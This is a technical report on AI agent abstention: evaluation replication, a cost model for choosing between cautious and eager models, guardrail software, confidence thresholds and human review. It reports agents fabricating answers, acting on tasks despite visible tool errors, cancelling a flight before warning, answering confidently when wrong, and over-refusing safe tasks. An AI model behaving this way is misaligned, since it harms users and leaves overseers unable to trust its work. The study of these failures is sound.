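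Suppose a company considers a change of less than five points in the abstention rate unimportant, and wants to show that a new version of a model stays within that limit. If both versions are as steady as GPT-5.5 and each is run once on AgentAbstain's 253 abstention tasks, the measured change would have to be below about 1.6 points. GPT-5.5's first two runs differed by 2.4 points, so they would have failed this test even though the model was the same. With three runs of each version, the measured change could be up to about 3 points.

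### A sequence of replications

It helps to repeat the same test first and then change one thing at a time, because the effect of any change has to exceed the ordinary difference between runs.

1. Same request. Run every item at least three times, on different days. If the outcomes differ, the model's decisions on individual items are unstable. Perfect agreement can be false. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed on the requests at first returned a stored copy of an earlier response in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

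2. New items. Test the model on fresh items of the same kind. If the rate changes by more than its confidence interval allows, it depended on the particular items. Liu and colleagues published a program that generates new pairs of tasks, which also guards against models having seen the old ones in training.

3. Reworded prompt. Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases, with two experts checking that they mean the same thing. If the rate changes, the original result applies to one wording. A clause that tells the model to be cautious is not a paraphrase, because it changes what the prompt asks for.

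4. Second judge. Have a judge from another vendor label the saved replies, which requires no new runs of the tested models. If the result changes, it came at least partly from the labelling. Human labels are then necessary to find out which judge is closer to the truth.

5. Second harness or host. Change only one of them at a time. If the result changes, it describes the model in combination with that software or server.

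6. Next version. Run the same items on the successor, using the old version's run-to-run differences as the baseline. If the rate moves further than that, the claim applies only to the version tested, and users have to test again after every update.

7. Independent team. Other researchers write their own items and code from the published description. If they get a different result, the original may have been a chance finding or depended on a choice that nobody reported.

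Few published studies give enough information for an independent replication. Anand checked 628 papers on language models, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Lin's minimum for a report includes the exact prompts, raw outputs, model version, settings, dates and code, along with the unit of analysis and any correction for multiple comparisons. The raw outputs should include each run separately, because readers cannot calculate a flip rate or the two variances from a table of averages.

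## Using the behaviour to assign tasks

A company with access to several models could use these differences to divide its work. It would give tasks where information is often missing and mistakes do serious harm, such as payments, to a model that readily abstains. It would give tasks where gaps are rare or mistakes do little harm, such as drafting summaries, to a model that readily answers. Whether this helps depends on how often information is missing and how much harm each kind of error does.

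### Weighing the two errors

The expected loss per task is

L = *m* × *a* × W + (1 − *m*) × *b* × U

where *m* is the share of tasks with a gap, *a* is the model's failure rate when information is missing, W is the cost of a wrong action, *b* is the failure rate when the information is present, and U is the cost of an uncompleted task.

Liu and colleagues report in AgentAbstain that Claude Opus 4.7 correctly handled 79.0% of the tasks that called for abstention and 76.1% of the complete ones, so its failure rates are 21.0% (*a*) and 23.9% (*b*). Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly handled 65.2% and 90.4%, so its failure rates are 34.8% (*a*) and 9.6% (*b*).

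Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 have a gap. Opus would mishandle about 21 of those 100 and fail to finish 215 of the other 900. Gemini would mishandle 35 and fail to finish 86. Choosing Opus therefore avoids about 14 wrong actions but leaves about 129 more tasks unfinished, which is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about 9 times as much as an unfinished task. If an unfinished task costs $5 of an employee's time, a wrong action has to cost more than about $47 to justify choosing Opus.

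For any two models, the more cautious one is cheaper when

W/U > [(1 − *m*)/*m*] × (difference in *b*)/(difference in *a*)

For Opus and Gemini, the last fraction is close to 1, so the threshold is roughly the number of complete tasks per incomplete one. A third option is to use neither model and have people do everything. In the formula, this is a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 100%. The table shows how large W/U has to be for each choice.

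| Share of tasks with a gap | Opus beats Gemini above | Using no model beats Opus above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 359 |
| 5% | 20 | 69 |
| 10% | 9 | 33 |
| 25% | 3 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

At *m* = 10%, Opus is the best of the three options only if a wrong action is between 9 and 33 times as bad as an uncompleted task. A mistaken bank transfer could easily be more than 33 times as bad, in which case neither model should make transfers unsupervised.

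On the published scores, the same calculation rules out all but three of the 17 models, since no other model gives the smallest loss at any combination of *m*, W and U. The third is Gemini 3 Flash, which at *m* = 10% gives the smallest loss only if a wrong action is at most about half as harmful as an uncompleted task.

### How far the threshold moves

The four success rates are estimates from about 260 tasks of each kind. For example, the 95% interval for success on complete tasks is 86.8% to 93.9% for Gemini and 70.8% to 81.1% for Opus. If the errors in the four rates are independent, a 95% interval for the threshold at *m* = 10% is about 5 to 20. A company whose wrong actions cost ten times as much as its uncompleted tasks can't tell from these data which model is cheaper.

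The best choice also depends on the harness. When Opus ran in OpenClaw, on a different host as well, it handled 69.5% of the complete tasks and 92.2% of those that called for abstention. This lowers the threshold against Gemini from 9 to 7. Opus in its original harness is then no longer the best choice at any cost ratio, because Gemini is better below 7 and Opus in OpenClaw is better above it.

Scoring silent halts differently has a larger effect than either. The failure rate *a* includes them, but a silent halt is closer to an uncompleted task than to a wrong action, and Gemini halts silently much more often than Opus. If silent halts are scored as uncompleted tasks instead, the threshold rises from 9 to about 34. The choice between the models therefore depends heavily on whether silent halts do harm, which the company has to judge for itself.

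### What the formula leaves out

The rates average over eight reasons to abstain, and Opus does not lead on all of them. Liu and colleagues report that, on pairs whose complete version each model had handled, Gemini abstained correctly 76.1% of the time when a parameter was missing and Opus 73.0%. Both always abstained correctly when a tool was absent, but when a tool was broken, Opus did so 96.2% of the time and Gemini 60.3%. A company whose users mostly forget details such as booking codes may therefore gain nothing by choosing Opus, however harmful a wrong action would be. Each comparison rests on fewer than 40 pairs, which is a reason to test the models locally rather than rely on the average.

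The formula also weights every wrong action equally. In practice, one wrong transfer may do more harm than a thousand badly named files. This would matter less if models were more careful when more was at stake, but Liu and colleagues found little sign that they are. The judge counted 63.0% of responses as refusals on tasks that change something, such as sending an email, and 62.0% on tasks that only require a report.

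The timing of a model's warning also matters. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late to recover the seat.

The formula does not penalize correct abstention, although each question takes up a user's time and may delay the work. It also leaves out the models' price and speed, and how well they complete tasks.

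### How small rates add up

A fabrication rate that looks negligible for one call can become a near certainty over many. If each call has a probability *p* of fabrication and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one fabrication in N calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

The best model in the RIKER document tests fabricated answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions. At that rate, the chance of at least one fabrication passes 50% after 58 unanswerable questions and reaches 95% after 250. If only one question in ten is unanswerable, it takes about ten times as many questions to reach the same risk.

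The calculation works for a stream of new requests, even if some are much riskier than others, as long as they come from the same mix as the test. It doesn't work when the same requests are repeated. GPT-5.5 failed 35.4% of its runs on the AgentAbstain tasks that called for abstention. If those failures were independent, 73% of the tasks would have had at least one failure in three runs, and 4% would have had three. In fact, 44% had at least one and 28% had three.

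Failures therefore affect fewer requests than the formula predicts, but they recur on the same ones. A company that sends the same type of request every day may never have a problem with it, or may have one nearly every day. Retrying also helps little, because a request that failed once will probably fail again.

Safety failures are similarly concentrated. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent harmful requests to four models, first three times each and then 20 to 100 times. With three attempts, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failures, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. The estimates for most prompts settled only after about 20 to 50 attempts.

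Independence can also fail because of a fault outside the model. If an upload system breaks for an hour, every request that needs a file during that hour arrives without it, and a model that tends to describe absent images will do so for every user.

### Checking the inputs in software

Software can catch some gaps without relying on the model's judgement. Before sending a request, it can check that a file has arrived, is not empty and has the expected type. Before carrying out a tool call, it can check that every required field has a value and that the last tool did not return an error.

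The last of these checks, a program that halts the task when an essential tool fails, could be particularly useful because it doesn't depend on the model to act on the tool's output. Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of the failures on AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to abstain appears only in a tool's output, the agent had already received that output when it went ahead.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested a fuller version of this idea. Their software sits between the model and its tools and runs three checks on each call. It checks that the required fields are present, queries the system up to five times to confirm that it is in the expected state, and uses a separate GPT-4o model to check whether the user has authorised the action. That model reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. If a check fails, the software blocks the call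 and names what is missing. It then asks the user, checks again or hands the task to a person.

They ran seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, such as a bonus payment with no amount given, and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied all the necessary details. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Measure | No safeguard | Instruction only | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
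| GPT-4o | Hazards blocked | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | Safe tasks done | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hazards blocked | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Safe tasks done | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hazards blocked | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safe tasks done | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazards blocked | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% |
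| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe tasks done | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

With the checks in place, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 90.8% of the hazards, compared with 50.8% to 80.0% without a safeguard. Some of the unblocked hazards may be harmless, because an agent that declines without calling a tool never triggers the software. If this result holds more widely, good checks make the choice of model much less important for safety.

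The results for safe tasks are harder to interpret. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points. Opus 4.6 also went from completing 7 of them to completing 19, even though software that can only block calls cannot make a cautious model act more often. Each condition had its own system prompt, which may explain part of the gain.

A check for required fields doesn't catch guessed values. One remedy is to make the model show where each value came from. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* describes prompting Microsoft Copilot to write "Not documented" for absent values and to attach a passage from the patient's notes to every value it reported. A program could then check whether the passage appears in the notes, and a person could check whether it supports the value.

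Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a fixed set of payroll operations, but expect it to become a burden for a system with hundreds of different tools.

Checks also change which model is the better choice. If software catches 80 of the 100 gaps in the earlier example, 20 incomplete tasks remain alongside the 900 complete ones. The cost ratio at which Opus becomes preferable to Gemini then rises from 9 to about 47. This assumes the gaps the software misses are no harder for the models than those it catches, which may be optimistic.

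### Blocking unsupported answers

Some gaps leave no trace that a simple program can detect, as when a contract arrives intact but does not mention a notice period. Another approach is to test the model's answer before the user sees it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that scores each answer on three signals between 0 and 1. A is the agreement between three sampled answers, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

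1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Hintsanen tested the gate and an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient, separately and together, on three older OpenAI models. The test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained, as a share of all 50 questions.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
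| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

For the two GPT-4o models, the gate added nothing to the instruction. The combination also had the same one false abstention in ten answerable questions as the instruction alone. The gate helped most with GPT-3.5-turbo in a second test of 100 questions with no supporting text, where it raised abstention from 62% with the instruction alone to 100%.

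That second result is less impressive than it looks. Without supporting text, C is zero, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. This blocks most answers from memory, including correct ones, but the test counted every answer as wrong, so blocking a correct one never counted as an error.

The gate did worst on questions where two sources disagreed. For both GPT-4o models, it let through answers to 70% of these questions, because the model kept answering from the same source. The answers were consistent and used words from the text, so all three signals looked good. A gate based on agreement therefore misses fabricated answers that stay the same across runs.

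The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question. That is hard to justify for a two-line customer enquiry when one sentence in the prompt works as well. The system makes more sense for high-stakes decisions with a model that follows instructions poorly, though a better model may be cheaper than the extra calls.

### Calibrated thresholds and routing

A company can also let a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold set from data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for this. The model states its confidence in each answer, and a correction step converts this into an estimated probability that the answer is right. If the estimate is above the threshold, the answer goes out automatically. Otherwise, it goes to a person.

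Coverage is the share of requests the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose that at some threshold the model answers 300 of 500 test requests and gets 6 of them wrong. Coverage is 60% and the observed risk is 2%, but the true risk could plausibly be as high as 4%. The procedure uses such an upper limit, so a company that tolerates at most 3% risk would have to raise the threshold and accept lower coverage.

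Routing applies the same idea to choosing between models. A router predicts which model suits a request, while a cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the request on if the answer looks doubtful. *RACER* (2026) adds a "null" model to the router's list, so that the router can abstain on a request instead of choosing a real model, and uses labelled data to set a threshold that keeps the risk within a chosen limit.

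In a cascade, the errors accepted at each stage add up. If the first model answers 70% of requests with a 5% error rate and the second answers the rest with a 10% error rate, 6.5% of all answers are wrong. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that routing rules alone do not check whether each stage stays within its share of the allowed error. The paper uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets thresholds from labelled examples to keep the average error below a limit.

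These guarantees hold on average over requests like those in the calibration data, not for any particular payment, and they lapse when the mix of requests or the model version changes. They also need a confidence signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because with a poor signal, meeting a strict limit means sending nearly every request to a person.

The best signal depends on the task. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that agreement between models works less well for short factual questions without supporting documents, where the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens are a better guide. It also notes that earlier studies of cascades did not check how much of the benefit came simply from recognising hard questions by their wording.

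Passing on more requests does not always help, either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a chain of three judges in which each judge passed the cases it was least sure of to the next. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first judge passed on 20–30% of cases. For another type, passing on any cases made the results worse.

### Sending cases to people

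Human review is the usual fallback, but people cannot check everything, so there must be a way to choose which cases they review. The simplest is to tell the model to decline when it is unsure. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on real hospital records in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry*. Hospitals send data on heart procedures to a national registry by answering a set of questions about each patient, which trained staff normally do by reading the patient's file. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones, and both were told to decline unless confident.

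The models declined 43 of 4,214 times (1%), and 9% of their answers were wrong. A hospital that reviewed only the declined cases would have missed all of those errors.

The problem is clearest in the two questions with the lowest accuracy. The models gave the right reason for the patient's visit to the catheterisation lab in 3 of 25 cases, and the right arrival time in 5 of 25. They never declined to answer either question. They declined more often as questions became more ambiguous, from 0.2% in the simplest category to 4.9% in the hardest, but accuracy fell much further, from 96% to 62%.

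Most of the answers were somewhere in the records, so the study does not strictly measure fabrication. Two trained staff members working independently agreed about 98% of the time. Questions were often difficult because several documents gave different times for the same event. The study covered only 25 patients, so the figures for single questions are imprecise. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study. The gap between 1% declined and 9% wrong is still far too large for these limits to explain.

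Matheson and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Hintsanen's results give reason to doubt this method, because agreement was least informative when sources conflicted, and conflicting sources also make arrival times hard to determine.

Selecting cases by type of question looks more promising. The staff had sorted the questions by ambiguity before seeing any of the models' answers. The two most ambiguous categories contain about 15% of the answers and, calculated from the published accuracies, more than a third of the failures. Sending those questions to people would have caught far more errors than waiting for the model to decline, though it would still have missed most of them.

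The same problem arises when models grade medical answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but not all the models did. If a model gives a wrong grade instead of abstaining, the grade doesn't show that a physician should check it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that when an agent hands a case to a person, it should state what it tried, which condition it could not meet, and what the person now has to decide. An employee who receives only "task failed" has to start again.

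### Conditions for use

A company should assign work by a model's abstention behaviour only if it has measured that behaviour on its own tasks. It can turn real requests into pairs, as in AgentAbstain, and run both versions through the complete system, including any software checks, to get local values for *a* and *b*. A sample of past requests gives *m*, and the people who deal with mistakes can estimate the costs. If the preferred model changes within the plausible range of these values, the difference between the models is too uncertain to use for assigning work.

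The complete versions of the requests are especially important for a company that trains its own model. Rath found that small models trained on refusals tended to take any abstention option offered, even when refusals made up only 1% of the training examples. A test with only incomplete requests would not reveal this tendency.

The results apply to one configuration, so the company has to keep the model version, prompt, answer format, harness, host and settings the same. If a vendor offers both a general model name and a dated version, the dated version is safer because the vendor can switch the general name to a new model.

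Monitoring then has to cover both kinds of error. For each blocked or declined task, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording the time, the tool, the missing condition, the user's message, the recovery step and its outcome. A sudden rise in missing files probably means a broken upload system rather than a more cautious model. Fabricated answers leave no such record, so someone also has to check a random sample of the tasks the model completed without objection.

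After any change to the configuration, the company should repeat the paired test before relying on the old assignment. Broadwater suggests running repeated-sampling tests automatically whenever a model goes into service or changes version, as software teams already do with their code. Until it has the results, the company can keep running the old version if the vendor still offers it, and have people take over the tasks where a wrong action would do the most harm.
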